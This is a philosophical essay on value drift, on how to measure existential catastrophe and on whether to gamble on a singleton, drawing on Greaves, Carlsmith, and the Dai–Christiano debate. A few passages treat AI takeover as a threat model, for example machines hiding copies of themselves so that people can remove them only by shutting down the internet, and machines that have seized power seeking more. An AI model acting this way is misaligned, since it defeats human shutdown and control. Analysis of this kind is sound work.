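Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a worldwide dictatorship that will probably last until humans die out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. Suppose that before the takeover, a future worth 100 and a future worth nothing were equally likely, so the expected value was 50. After the takeover, the best possible future is still worth 100, because the dictatorship might fall and everything might then go well, but the expected value has dropped by 98 per cent, to 1.

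The measures can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a society has a 99.9 per cent chance of a future worth 50 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a future worth 1,000. The better future is possible only if its people stay unusually curious. If their curiosity fades, the value of the best open future falls by 95 per cent, from 1,000 to 50, but the expected value falls by less than 2 per cent, from 50.95 to 50.

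The best open future is an especially poor measure for changes in values, because values can change without making anything physically impossible. Successors who wanted only paperclips could still plant gardens, but they never would. Carlsmith makes a similar point about totalitarian regimes, which could choose a very good future if they wanted one. He compares this to his own freedom to jump out of a window, which he doesn't intend to do.

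Ord also suggests measuring expected value on the assumption that humanity follows the best possible policy. Greaves objects that this would exclude many of the cases people worry about. If dictators followed the best policy, they would step down, so their rule would not count as much of a loss. The same would be true of successors with terrible values, because they too would be assumed to follow the best policy.

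Plain expected value handles these cases better, but it can fall merely because we learn something. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future would fall, although nothing had made the future worse. Greaves gives the related example of a dictatorship that secretly uses AI to make itself permanent while the public still hopes to overthrow it. The public's expectations would collapse if it learned the truth, but the catastrophe was the takeover, not the discovery. Greaves therefore prefers to judge an event by what it would bring about rather than by what it would reveal. By this standard, a survey showing that our grandchildren no longer care about honesty would not itself be a catastrophe, though it might be evidence of one.

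The size of the loss also depends on what we expected beforehand. Suppose the future is worth 100 if compassion survives and 10 if it does not. If compassion had a 99 per cent chance of surviving, losing it reduces the expected value by 90 per cent, from 99.1 to 10. If it had a 1 per cent chance, losing it reduces the expected value by 8 per cent, from 10.9 to 10. Someone who always thought drift would destroy compassion could therefore deny that its loss was a catastrophe, though the resulting world is the same in both cases.

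Definitions of catastrophe usually refer to an event, which makes gradual drift hard to classify. Small losses can add up over many generations even if no single generation's changes would count as a catastrophe, so it seems sensible to judge the process as a whole.

### How large a loss, and compared with what

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. On this definition, people can suffer more than one. For example, they lose most of the expected value when a dictatorship takes over, and most of what is left if they later lose their only chance of escape. If they escape instead, the expected value rises enormously, which the paper calls an existential eucatastrophe. A change in values could also be a eucatastrophe. If people in 1700 had good reason to think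 slavery would last forever, the spread of opposition to it may have greatly increased the expected value of the future.

Nobody has settled what fraction of value must be lost for the loss to count as large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. In the forum thread *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one participant counts a loss of 10 per cent as a catastrophe. Another replies that some people would regard a future with 90 per cent of the possible value as more or less a complete success.

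Measuring the fraction of value lost also requires a zero point. Greaves uses the value of the future if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. A future with more suffering than happiness might then count as a loss of more than 100 per cent. This zero point suits people who think extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves accepts that others would need a different one.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer deciding whether to switch on an AI agent. They argue that the best possible outcome is a poor point of comparison for defining catastrophe, because an agent can fall short of it and still do a lot of good. The worst possible outcome is also unsuitable, because only a malicious agent would aim for it, and most people who worry about AI are worried about indifference. People who clear a rainforest, for example,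 harm its animals terribly, but less than if they set out to torture them.

Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. Baseline value is what the designer would get without the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm, but perhaps no more than breaking a vase. Orthogonal value is the expected value of a world whose history has nothing to do with what the designer wants. To make this precise, they take a random sequence of states that is independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The degree of catastrophe is then the share of the distance between the two reference points that the agent makes the designer lose:

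degree of catastrophe = (baseline − result) ÷ (baseline − orthogonal)

Their main example is a 48-by-48 grid with one best square and one worst square. Human effort has already brought the world fairly close to the best square and tends to bring it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected improvement. A path that ignores human preferences is just as likely to pass near the worst square as the best, so the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that reduced the total to 3.9 would score 50 per cent, because it would have undone half of what people had achieved or were on course to achieve.

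In the computer game Minecraft, players build things out of blocks. If every block in a player's world were replaced with a random block or with air, she would lose the city she had spent years building. But the new world would almost certainly not contain whatever she dreaded most, such as a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a similar gap, between contemporary value and primordial value, and places the threshold for catastrophe between the two. Contemporary value is the best average result from an agent that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. Primordial value is the best average result from an agent that knows how to get what it wants, but whose goal reflects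 no information about people's preferences or the world. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange everything into some arbitrary pattern. Here the danger comes from competence, since an incompetent robot does little harm whatever its goals are.

### From one AI agent to a population

A change in a population's values might make the future worse than the best possible one, worse than it would otherwise have been, or no better than if nobody had ever tried to improve it. These losses are very different, so people who call all of them catastrophes will misunderstand one another. The successors' competence also matters, because a population with strange values but only primitive technology could do little to affect the galaxy.

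Other parts carry over less well. The designer has fixed preferences, whereas the members of a population disagree with one another and their preferences are what is changing. The designer can also leave the agent switched off, but parents cannot have children who are certain to keep their values. The baseline for a population therefore includes whatever drift would have happened anyway, and nobody knows what that would be.

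People also adapt to their surroundings. Marklund and colleagues note that humans want oxygen and have plenty of it because they evolved on Earth, not because anyone chose how much there should be. Our descendants may come to want whatever their world provides, so their contentment would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing.

The grid example also gives each step only 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. If each step were a generation, people fifty generations from now would count for about half a per cent as much as people today, and slow drift would hardly affect the result. Anyone using this method for the distant future would need a much lower discount rate.

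Even with a good measure of value, we rarely know enough to calculate how much harm a change in values will do, so we have to rely on features that are easier to observe: whether people can reverse the change, how widely it affects them, how deeply it affects them, how fast it happens and what causes it. Nobody seems to have proposed these five features together as tests of whether a change in a population's values is catastrophic. Bostrom and Ord include permanence in their definitions, while Greaves treats permanence, irreversibility and conditions on the cause as optional additions. The other tests come from work on related subjects, such as lock-in, fragile value and the control of AI.

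### Whether later people could undo the change

A change in values is reversible in practice only if later people are able to undo it and enough of them want to. The second condition often fails because, as Hanson notes in *Old Folks See Culture Change*, people whose deep values have changed won't want to change them back. People can also protect a preference by wanting to keep it, as in Forethought's example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep this preference.

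When people gradually hand over important decisions to machines, whether the result is catastrophic can depend on whether they can reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count the handover as an existential outcome only if humanity permanently loses its influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way to regain it. The handover is at worst a mistake if people can still replace the machines and might want to, but it may be a catastrophe if they can't, even if everyone is rich.

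The test is misleading when a temporary change does enormous harm. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates more people this century than humanity could otherwise expect to have from the year 2200 onwards, and tortures them all. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, though nothing about it is permanent except the loss to the victims. The test can also mislead when a permanent change is good. Most people would be delighted if the world's rejection of slavery turned out to be irreversible.

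Bostrom's safety pacts try to make value changes reversible, and can let a trusted copy undo changes to an upload's mind. They meet both conditions, because the copy has the power to act and still holds the old values. If the upload makes herself better at her job but loses her sense of humour, the copy can notice the loss even if she does not mind it.

A whole population could try something similar by changing in stages, with one group keeping the old values for fifty years while everyone else tried the new ones. But this group would need enough power to reverse a change that most people now liked, which would be dangerous to give to anyone. The group would also preserve the moral mistakes of its time. One appointed by slaveholders in 1750 would probably have reversed abolition. Appointing a new group after every change would reduce this problem, but each group would judge only the latest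 change, so a series of small changes could still lead to any values at all.

### How much of the world changes

The breadth of a change in values can be measured by the share of people, resources or separate cultures it affects, and these measures can give different results. Suppose 1 per cent of people own 90 per cent of the world's wealth and come to care only about prestige. Almost everyone has kept their old values, but most of what civilisation produces now serves the new ones. The number of cultures matters because a value can spread again if even one independent culture keeps it. The world loses very little if a single religious order gives up music, but music may never come back if every culture does.

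In a passage that Forethought quotes, Finnveden and colleagues apply their definition of lock-in to the world's values, counting only those of powerful actors. Powerless people who kept the old values would not prevent lock-in, no matter how many there were.

A broad change can also be trivial. If everyone came to prefer blue to red, nobody would have reason to mind. A narrow change can become important if the people who undergo it multiply, as the Hutterites do. A group whose share shrinks can still get richer if the total grows enough. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports a related point by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways humans might be disempowered and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

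### Which values change

In one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace says that she enjoys broccoli and also likes eating food she enjoys. She wouldn't mind if her tastes changed, but she wouldn't want to stop caring whether she enjoyed her food. Her concern for enjoyment is deeper than her taste for broccoli in the sense that it gives her a reason to eat broccoli now and something else later if her tastes change.

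The depth of the lost value can determine which of two otherwise similar changes is catastrophic. If two populations of equal size each lose one value over the same century, the one that stops enjoying spicy food can eat something else, but the one that stops caring whether strangers suffer will change its laws, its hospitals and its treatment of every weaker group it meets. Some values may be so deep that nothing else is worth much without them, and consciousness is the most widely accepted example of something a good future must contain.

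A shallow change in values can do great harm. If a billion people became slightly fonder of chicken, farmers might raise billions more birds in crowded sheds, even though nobody's attitude to animals had changed. A deep change can also be an improvement. If a society lost its desire for revenge, it would lose something that had shaped its stories, laws and idea of honour, but most of us would not call this a catastrophe.

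### How fast the change happens

Carlsmith explains that speed matters in the case of AI because gradual progress gives people time to learn from early failures, recall products, pass laws and change how they build the next systems. If progress is very fast, they have less time for this, society is in greater upheaval, and anyone a few months ahead has a larger advantage.

By the same reasoning, the speed at which values change can determine whether a mistake stays local or becomes a catastrophe. Suppose a new way of raising children leaves them unable to trust anyone, but nobody can tell until the children are 30. If the practice spreads evenly over 200 years, about 15 per cent of families will have adopted it when the first results appear, and the rest can still refuse. If it spreads in ten years, every family will have adopted it by then, and there will be no other group to compare them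 with.

A slow change in values is reassuring only if someone keeps track of it. People tend to treat the world of their childhood as normal, so a loss spread over ten generations may alarm nobody, while the same loss within a decade would cause an outcry. A fast change isn't necessarily bad, either. If a country came to abhor torture within a year, its prisoners would benefit from the speed.

### What causes the change

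Carlsmith worries specifically about humans losing power unintentionally. He thinks sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right, but that humanity should choose this deliberately and with full knowledge of what it is doing. He puts the probability at 95 per cent that it would be an existential catastrophe if nearly all humans permanently and unintentionally lost power.

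The same initial division of resources can be something people want or something forced on them. In one world, people might give half of their resources to machines after decades of discussion, because they have concluded that the machines deserve it. In another, they might agree to give up half because the machines have hidden so many copies of themselves that people could get rid of them only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Carlsmith also doubts that a forced arrangement would be stable, because machines that had already seized power would have reasons to seek more.

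The cause of a change in values is easy to misjudge. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson says that such changes usually come from a fight between factions, and that the winners tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. If we relied on those stories, we might think people had reasoned their way to a change when one side had simply won.

A change in values can come about for good reasons and still have bad results. After long and honest debate, a population might conclude that digital minds cannot suffer, and then create trillions of them for unpleasant work. If that conclusion was wrong, the minds could suffer however careful the debate had been. A population might also become kinder for a silly reason, such as copying a popular singer, and still be much better off.

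### Caste as a test case

In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) estimate how much a lasting change matters by multiplying three quantities. Persistence is how long some feature of the world lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the feature would not have existed without a given event. Significance is the average value the feature adds or removes during this extra time. In their example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, so the event adds only the first and fourth. Its persistence is 4, its contingency is one half and its significance is 4.5. The total difference is therefore 9, which equals the feature's value in the first period plus its value in the fourth.

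India's caste system, which ranks people by birth and ties many of them to hereditary occupations, has clearly lasted a long time. The geneticist David Reich found that groups living side by side in the same village typically differ genetically two to three times as much as northern and southern Europeans do, so some of them must have married almost entirely among themselves for thousands of years. A hymn in the Rig Veda, composed in the second millennium BC, describes the gods making priests from the mouth of a sacrificed being and labourers from his feet. The evidence that people at the bottom lived badly throughout this period is weaker, partly because few ancient texts survived the Indian climate.

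Caste also seems important. Being despised probably harms people at the bottom more than being revered benefits people at the top, in which case a caste system reduces total well-being even if it leaves total wealth unchanged.

It is harder to tell whether India could have avoided the caste system. Assigning work by birth wastes talent, so competition probably did not make caste necessary. Related peoples in ancient Persia, Greece and Rome seem to have had weaker systems of hereditary classes, and nothing like caste survives there. But something about ancient Indian politics may have made caste almost inevitable.

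Suppose caste has done one unit of harm per century for thirty centuries, and that a different political history would have ended it after ten. Its contingency is two-thirds, and the avoidable harm is 20 units. If nothing could have ended it sooner, the avoidable harm is zero, although the same people suffered just as much. Contingency therefore helps us decide which changes are worth trying to prevent, but not how bad they are. Thirty centuries would be only 0.3 per cent of the history of a civilisation that lasted a million years, so caste can be one of the worst things people have done to one another without being an existential catastrophe.

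### Three imagined cases

Suppose 10,000 people on a remote moon come to enjoy watching prisoners fight to the death, as Roman crowds did. Outsiders may have a strong duty to rescue the prisoners, but the colony hardly affects the value of civilisation as a whole. This would change if the colony grew much faster than everyone else, or if it began to create billions of conscious digital victims, in which case its share of the population would be a very poor measure of the harm it was doing.

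Suppose people all over the world lose interest in art over five centuries. The change may be temporary if they keep the museums and their children could still learn to love the art in them, but it will probably last if they edit their minds so that nobody can respond to art.

Finally, suppose the whole population consists of machines that feel nothing. The loss could hardly be greater, and nobody would be left to regret it. But Greaves points out that unconscious machines might create large numbers of other beings with very good lives, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe, even if humans had died out.

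| | Caste system | Isolated colony | Loss of interest in art | Successors without consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Partial, since India outlawed untouchability in 1950 | Doubtful without outside help | Good, unless people lose the capacity for art | Very poor |
| Breadth | A very large population, mostly in one region | 10,000 people | Nearly everyone | Everyone |
| Depth | Deep, because it affects who deserves respect | Deep, because cruelty becomes a pleasure | Disputed | As deep as possible |
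| Speed | Unclear, but probably slow | Perhaps a few generations | Five centuries | Fast or slow |
| Cause | Uncertain, perhaps conquest and religion | Isolation | Fashion, competition or choice | Competition, or a mistake about which minds are conscious |
| Verdict | A moral disaster, but not an existential one | A catastrophe for its victims, but not for the whole future | Depends on what one values | An existential catastrophe, with Greaves's exception |

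Holders of all five positions could accept the verdicts on caste and the colony, because neither ruins the prospects of civilisation as a whole. Most would also accept the verdict on successors without consciousness. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shiller and Faggella all treat consciousness as essential to a good future. People who judge a change by how it happens would probably agree, because it is hard to imagine well-informed people approving of such successors. If well-informed people did approve, though, this group would have trouble objecting. Hanson might disagree, because he hopes that civilisation will have descendants and that the universe will become more complex, and unconscious machines might satisfy both hopes.

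Proponents of different criteria disagree most about the loss of art. Bostrom includes art among the activities that arguably give human life much of its meaning, so he would presumably see its disappearance as a great loss. Yudkowsky's answer would depend on whether a future without art could still contain enough of what makes our other values worthwhile. Hanson was untroubled by the idea of descendants who had mostly lost interest in music, though he imagined them enjoying other arts. Those who care most about how values change would ask whether people gave up art after thinking about it or because competition left them no time for it. Those who welcome very different successors might accept the loss if whatever replaced art was at least as good.

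## Accepting drift or gambling on preventing it

Trying to stop value drift permanently is a gamble that could secure a very good future or produce a very bad one. Someone who expects drift to destroy most of the future's value can still reasonably refuse the gamble if it will probably fail and failure would be worse than drift.

### What the gambles are

The most familiar remedy is Bostrom's singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level of world order. An alliance of states might found one, or a company that built the most capable AI. Ideally, the singleton would use its police and machines to hold back groups that grew at everyone else's expense, while people continued to argue and change their minds. But whoever captured it could use the same police and machines for their own ends.

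People might instead write down one set of values and build machines to pursue it forever. No later ruler could abuse this arrangement, because no ruler would have discretion, but nobody could correct a mistake in it either. For example, a council that had done this in 1700 might have written careful rules about the duties of servants and none about the treatment of animals.

A worldwide ban on uncontrolled change would not require anyone to choose the right values, and people who disagreed about nearly everything else could support it. It might require people to get permission before editing their minds, copying uploads or settling other stars. However, it would have to bind those who stood to gain most from breaking it, so enforcing it would take much of the power of a singleton.

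In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith warns that people who want more control over the future tend to imagine their favourite version of that control, but may get a different one. They might get a totalitarian or merely incompetent government. The world might become static and uniform, with no further exploration or learning. Its rulers might behave like an old guild or monopoly that does its work badly and keeps better rivals out. He compares such rulers to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where power-maximizing values are concerned.

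Some of these failures would reinforce one another. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a global tyranny could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might help it survive, because officials can follow a ban on all change more easily than a ban on only those changes that threaten the regime. Its subjects would also have no free country to compare with their own.

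A world government could also create agreement through pressure rather than reflection. In an example from Forethought, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A world government could apply the same kind of pressure to any belief, and there would be no outsiders left to preserve it.

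### Why Wei Dai trusted neither competition nor a singleton

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was preparing for the possibility that a small team would build a "friendly" AI, designed to be safe and do good. That year, Wei Dai argued in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that such a team would have to make many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world forever. Philosophers have often made progress but have hardly ever settled an important question, so Dai asked how the team could be confident that it had settled several.

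One reader objected that this record is misleading, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once they have solved it. The motion of the planets, for example, moved from philosophy to physics. Dai replied that the problems that left philosophy generally had answers people could check by proof or experiment, and that the problems facing the designers of a friendly AI don't seem to be like that. Another reader quoted the philosopher David Chalmers on a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers. On thirty important questions, those who took a side typically split between 50–50 and 70–30.

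Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expected the true answers to fit on a page once people had cleared up their confusions. Dai thought the length of an answer had little to do with how hard it was to find. For example, the question of whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science, has a one-word answer that nobody has found. Dai worried that the team would reach wrong answers and believe they were right, not that it would fail and waste its donors' money. Dai said very able people had made this kind of mistake before. For example, those who devised utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, didn't notice problems that others found later.

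The chance of a mistake grows quickly with the number of assumptions. A team that must get ten independent questions right, with a 70 per cent chance on each, has about a 3 per cent chance of getting them all right. With a 90 per cent chance on each, it still has only about a 35 per cent chance. A design that let people correct some of the answers later would do better.

Dai was just as pessimistic about a future without a singleton. If AI improved gradually, so that no single team took control, Dai expected competition to cause a great deal of value drift and push incomes back towards subsistence. Dai thought that only a singleton could prevent this and that humanity would probably not act in time. By the time people saw the need, their values might already have drifted a long way, or settlers might have spread too far into space for anyone to govern them all.

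### Why Christiano thought a singleton unnecessary

Christiano disagreed with both halves of this argument. He doubted that a good outcome required anyone to solve hard philosophical problems first. People could build machines that pursued whatever their owners would have wanted after longer thought, or that left the owners in control and able to decide later. He said there are usually many ways to achieve something, and they are unlikely to all depend on the same impossible step.

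He also thought that value drift had little to do with whether there was a singleton. He saw the problem as how to pass on values that are hard to put into words. If a family could build machines that faithfully shared its values, it could keep those values whether the world had one power or a thousand.

Dai replied that the danger was aggregate drift. Some values are easier to hand to a machine than others. Someone who wants to fill the universe with a uniform substance that feels pleasure, or to make it as complex as possible, may think the goal is simple to specify and put each new AI to work on it at once. A researcher who wants fame this year and doesn't care what happens in a century may do the same. People with more complicated values would have to wait until they knew how to pass them on.

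Dai expected this delay to recur. AI would improve in bursts, often with new designs, and much of the safety work would have to wait until people had seen each design. Meanwhile, less careful people would copy their own machines and take over more of the economy. If careful people lost a tenth of their share at each of twenty advances, they would end up with about 12 per cent of their original share. Secure property rights would protect what they already owned on Earth, but most new wealth would go to others.

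Christiano accepted that a singleton could help by blocking a dangerous technology until people knew how to control it. But the same is true of dangerous advances in biology or physics, or even of early explosives, and this falls far short of showing that a singleton is necessary. He preferred to improve the odds in the race between safety work and AI. He would tentatively welcome a project that brought forward serious safety work by twice as much as it brought forward AI, and would consider a ratio of ten to one a clear win. He understood Dai to think that such a project would do harm at any ratio.

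They seem to disagree mainly about how far safety research will lag behind AI. Christiano's reply holds if the research can nearly keep up, because careful people then lose little at each advance, while Dai's argument holds if the gap reopens every time. Neither offered much evidence about the size of the gap, and Christiano complained that Dai's confidence rested on intuition and a few unrepresentative examples.

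If Dai is right that only a singleton can stop the drift and that nobody knows enough to found one safely, every option is bad. Dai thought more time before AI arrived would help, especially if people used it to raise human intelligence, which might reduce the danger somewhat even without a singleton. But one reader asked whether Dai expected a best-effort friendly AI to be worse than an unfriendly one or than human extinction. A gamble with poor odds can still be the best option available, so we need to compare it with what would happen otherwise.

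### What they thought drift would cost

Five years later, Dai and Christiano estimated the risks during their debate about how to describe changes in values. Dai thought the risk that well-intentioned AI would corrupt human values was about as great as the risk from AI with bad intentions. He put both above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years, meaning years as experienced by those living through them.

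Christiano guessed that trying to influence how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than working on AI's motives. Dai then asked how a loss of only 2 per cent from drift and corruption could fit with something else Christiano had said. Dai presumably got this figure by taking a tenth of 20 per cent. Christiano answered that his factor of ten applied to the value of the work, not the total at stake, so we should not treat 2 per cent as his considered estimate of the loss.

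Christiano gave a much larger figure when he sketched how someone might argue that drift is a serious danger. Human values may depend heavily on people's surroundings, and AI may change those surroundings far faster than it helps people understand the effects. If so, the change within one generation might halve the value of the future. He offered this only as one step in a possible argument, and he listed doubts about the argument as a whole.

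One of his doubts was that people who care about drift can already see roughly how to avoid it, if their AI systems do what they want. They could separate deliberation from competition, as he later proposed, if necessary by thinking in a sealed room until they were ready to take control of their resources. He also thought that most people do not care how their values change, so better methods might go unused. Dai drew the opposite lesson, that if people don't much care, the designers of AI systems will have more influence over what happens to human values, and it becomes more important that they know how to use it.

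### The chance of success a gamble needs

We can work out how likely a gamble must be to succeed before it is better than accepting drift. Let the best possible future be worth 1 and an empty one 0. The drifting future is worth v on average. A successful gamble produces a future worth V, and a failed one produces a future worth −L, where L is 0 if failure leaves nothing of value and positive if it creates something worse than nothing, such as a lasting tyranny full of suffering.

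If the gamble succeeds with probability p, its expected worth is pV − (1 − p)L. Setting this equal to v and solving for p gives the break-even chance:

p = (v + L) ÷ (V + L)

The table assumes that a successful gamble is worth 0.9, because even a good singleton would probably make some mistakes.

| Worth of the drifting future | Failure leaves nothing (L = 0) | Failure is bad (L = 0.5) | Failure is as bad as success is good (L = 0.9) |
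|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | 79% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 57% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 37% | 51% |

Someone like Hanson, who thinks that drift will leave a fairly good future, should gamble on preventing it only if success is very likely. Someone who thinks that drift will leave almost nothing of value should accept a one-in-fifty chance of success if the worst result is an empty universe. But if failure could be half as bad as the best future is good, even this person should want a better than one-in-three chance.

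MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is between 5 and 10 per cent of what it could be, which falls between the lower two rows. Using his estimate for v gives a break-even chance of 6 to 11 per cent when failure leaves nothing, and 39 to 43 per cent when L is 0.5. His estimate matches v only approximately, because it covers every future in which humanity survives, including those in which someone gambles.

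If value is fragile, a lower chance of success is enough to justify a gamble, but the gamble is also less likely to succeed. If small errors in values ruin the future, then drift will probably ruin it, and so will a singleton whose founders have made a small error. A team that has to get ten questions right, with an independent 70 per cent chance on each, has about a 3 per cent chance of success, which is just above the 2 per cent in the bottom row and far below the 37 per cent beside it. So Yudkowsky's premise favours gambling only if someone is much more likely than drift to get the values right.

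Some gambles can also fail harmlessly. Talks about a world government, for example, might collapse and leave values drifting as before. The chance of success then matters less than its ratio to the chance of a bad failure, which has to exceed (v + L) ÷ (V − v). If v is 0.3 and L is 0.5, success must be at least 1.33 times as likely as a bad failure. Talks with a 12 per cent chance of success, an 8 per cent chance of producing a tyranny and an 80 per cent chance of collapse would be just worth holding.

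### When losses build up

The worth of a drifting future depends on how long the drift continues. Suppose each generation's changes remove 5 per cent of the remaining value. After 14 generations, or about four centuries, 49 per cent remains, and after 50 generations only 8 per cent. If a bad failure has L = 0.5, the break-even chance is 71 per cent for someone who expects drift to stop after 14 generations and 41 per cent for someone who expects it to stop after 50.

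Small losses of this kind are easy to misread because they can be either totals or rates per generation. A total loss of 2 per cent from drift is hardly a reason to risk anything, but if drift removes 2 per cent of the remaining value in each generation, 36 per cent is left after 50 generations. At Christiano's hypothetical rate of 50 per cent per generation, only 3 per cent is left after five.

The calculation assumes that each generation loses the same proportion of value. If human nature limits how far values can drift, the losses will level off, and a drifting future might keep most of its worth however long it lasts. Changes we would endorse on reflection are not losses, so the 5 per cent must be a net loss, after subtracting improvements. Someone who thinks most past changes were improvements may doubt that there is a net loss.

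### Whether a share of the future is enough

People who agree about everything that will happen can still disagree about whether to gamble, because they value resources differently. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, which summarises MacAskill and Moorhouse's case that very good futures are a narrow target, classifies ethical views by how much value extra resources could add. If value is linear in resources, as many utilitarians believe, a second galaxy full of happy people is worth as much as the first. On other views, the first galaxy is worth far more than the second, and there may be a limit to how good things can get.

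Suppose that drift will leave people who share your values with a tenth of all resources, while a gamble on preventing it would leave them with everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If you value resources linearly, accepting drift is worth a tenth as much as a successful gamble, so gambling is better if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If a tenth of all resources is enough for 90 per cent of what you care about, gambling is better only if the chance is above 90 per cent.

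People with linear values may also find it harder to improve their position peacefully. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, two groups that both value resources linearly are much less likely to find a trade that benefits both. If each wants as many galaxies as possible, one group often gains only what the other loses.

The share of the universe that good values keep may depend on whether settlers can defend what they reach. A reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80 per cent chance that defenders have the advantage in space, because attackers would have to send their forces across enormous distances. On that basis, the reader estimated that leaving power-maximizers completely unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. If this were the only loss, the drifting future would be worth 0.8, and a gamble worth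 0.9 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed would need at least an 89 per cent chance of success to match it.

The estimate covers only what power-maximizers would take from others, not any drift among people who were safe behind their own defences. It also averages two very different cases. Power-maximizers take little if defence has the advantage, but may take nearly everything if it doesn't. Finding out which is true before gambling would therefore help a great deal. The reader still wanted strong precautions until people knew the answer, and pointed out two other dangers. A race to launch the first probes might favour people who didn't stop to think. And if physics allows someone to trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy everything it reached, a small group could do unlimited harm unless somebody policed every region of space.

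### Caution about risk

The break-even formula treats a guaranteed future worth 0.3 and a one-in-three chance of 0.9 as equally good, though many people would prefer the guaranteed one. We can represent this caution by taking the square root of how far each outcome lies above the worst one, which makes a given improvement count for more when the outcome is closer to the worst. With L = 0.5, this raises the break-even chance from 57 to 76 per cent when the drifting future is worth 0.3, and from 37 to 61 per cent when it is worth 0.02.

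But accepting drift is risky too. Suppose the drifting future has a 57 per cent chance of being worth 0.9 and a 43 per cent chance of being worth −0.5. Its average worth is still 0.3, but it is the same bet as a gamble that just breaks even, so a cautious person has no reason to prefer either. A cautious person should favour drift only if its possible outcomes are less extreme than the gamble's. Hanson seems to think they are. Anyone who fears that competition will lead to widespread suffering has less reason to agree.

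### Gambling later

People who refuse a gamble today may be able to take it later, when they know more. Suppose that an attempt to found a singleton now has a 40 per cent chance of producing a future worth 0.9, and that failure is worth −0.5. The attempt's expected worth is only 0.06. Ten generations of study might raise the chance of success to 80 per cent. If drift in the founders' values reduced the worth of success by 5 per cent per generation, success would then be worth only 0.54 by our standards, but the attempt's expected worth would be 0.33. After 50 generations, even a 95 per cent chance of success would give an expected worth of just 0.04, because success would be worth so little by our standards.

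Waiting therefore helps as long as people learn faster than they drift and the opportunity remains. Competition threatens both conditions. Assadi notes that even if people later get a chance to stop competing and choose their future, competition may already have changed what they want. Dai's point about space settlement implies that the chance could disappear.

A master's thesis in economics on value drift shows why people might gamble too early even when everyone would gain from some delay. In its model, somebody must eventually make one irreversible decision, and each generation can either make it or leave it to the next. Later generations know more about the world but want different things. Each generation's loss grows with the square of the distance between its own preferences and those of the generation that decides.

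The following example has three generations, and each generation's preferences are one unit away from those of the generation before. Everyone loses 3 points because of ignorance if the first generation decides, 1.5 if the second does, and none if the third does.

| Who decides | First generation's loss | Second generation's loss | Third generation's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
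| Second | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The first generation would most like the second to decide, in which case the first would lose 2.5 points. But it knows that the second would pass the decision to the third, and then the first would lose 4. So it decides at once and loses 3, although this is by far the worst result for the three generations together. If it could bind the second generation to decide, both would be better off than if the first had decided at once.

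The thesis suggests that taxes and subsidies across time could correct this by rewarding early generations for their patience at the expense of later ones. In practice, the early generations would have to consume more and leave debts to their successors. This might work for an investment in energy technology, but it is harder to imagine a payment that would persuade people to accept a future ruled by values they hated.

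In another version of the model, preferences vary at random around a fixed average. Each generation leaves the decision to its successors only if its preferences are close enough to the average. A generation with unusual preferences expects the next one to disagree with it, so it makes the decision itself. If the same is true of real gambles, the people most eager to fix the future's values now may be those whose values few others will share.

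These results depend on the assumption that losses grow with the square of distance. If losses grew in proportion to distance instead, the model would predict either that the first generation decides immediately or that every generation passes the decision on until the end. The model also treats every generation's preferences as equally valid, so it cannot represent moral progress, and it assumes that nobody can influence how preferences drift.

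### Whose success it would be

A successful gamble may be worth much more to the people who take it than to everyone else. Suppose a religious movement and a secular one both value the drifting future at 0.3. Each could try to found a singleton, with a 60 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth 0.9 by the founder's values and 0.2 by the other movement's, and failure would be worth nothing to either. Each movement therefore expects 0.54 from its own attempt and 0.12 from its rival's. This gives each a reason to try first and to sabotage the other, which makes failure more likely for both.

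If they designed a singleton together, it might be worth only 0.6 to each. At the same odds, its expected worth would be 0.36, which is still better than drift for both. Neither would have a reason to sabotage it. A joint attempt would also be more likely to succeed, because it would have fewer enemies.

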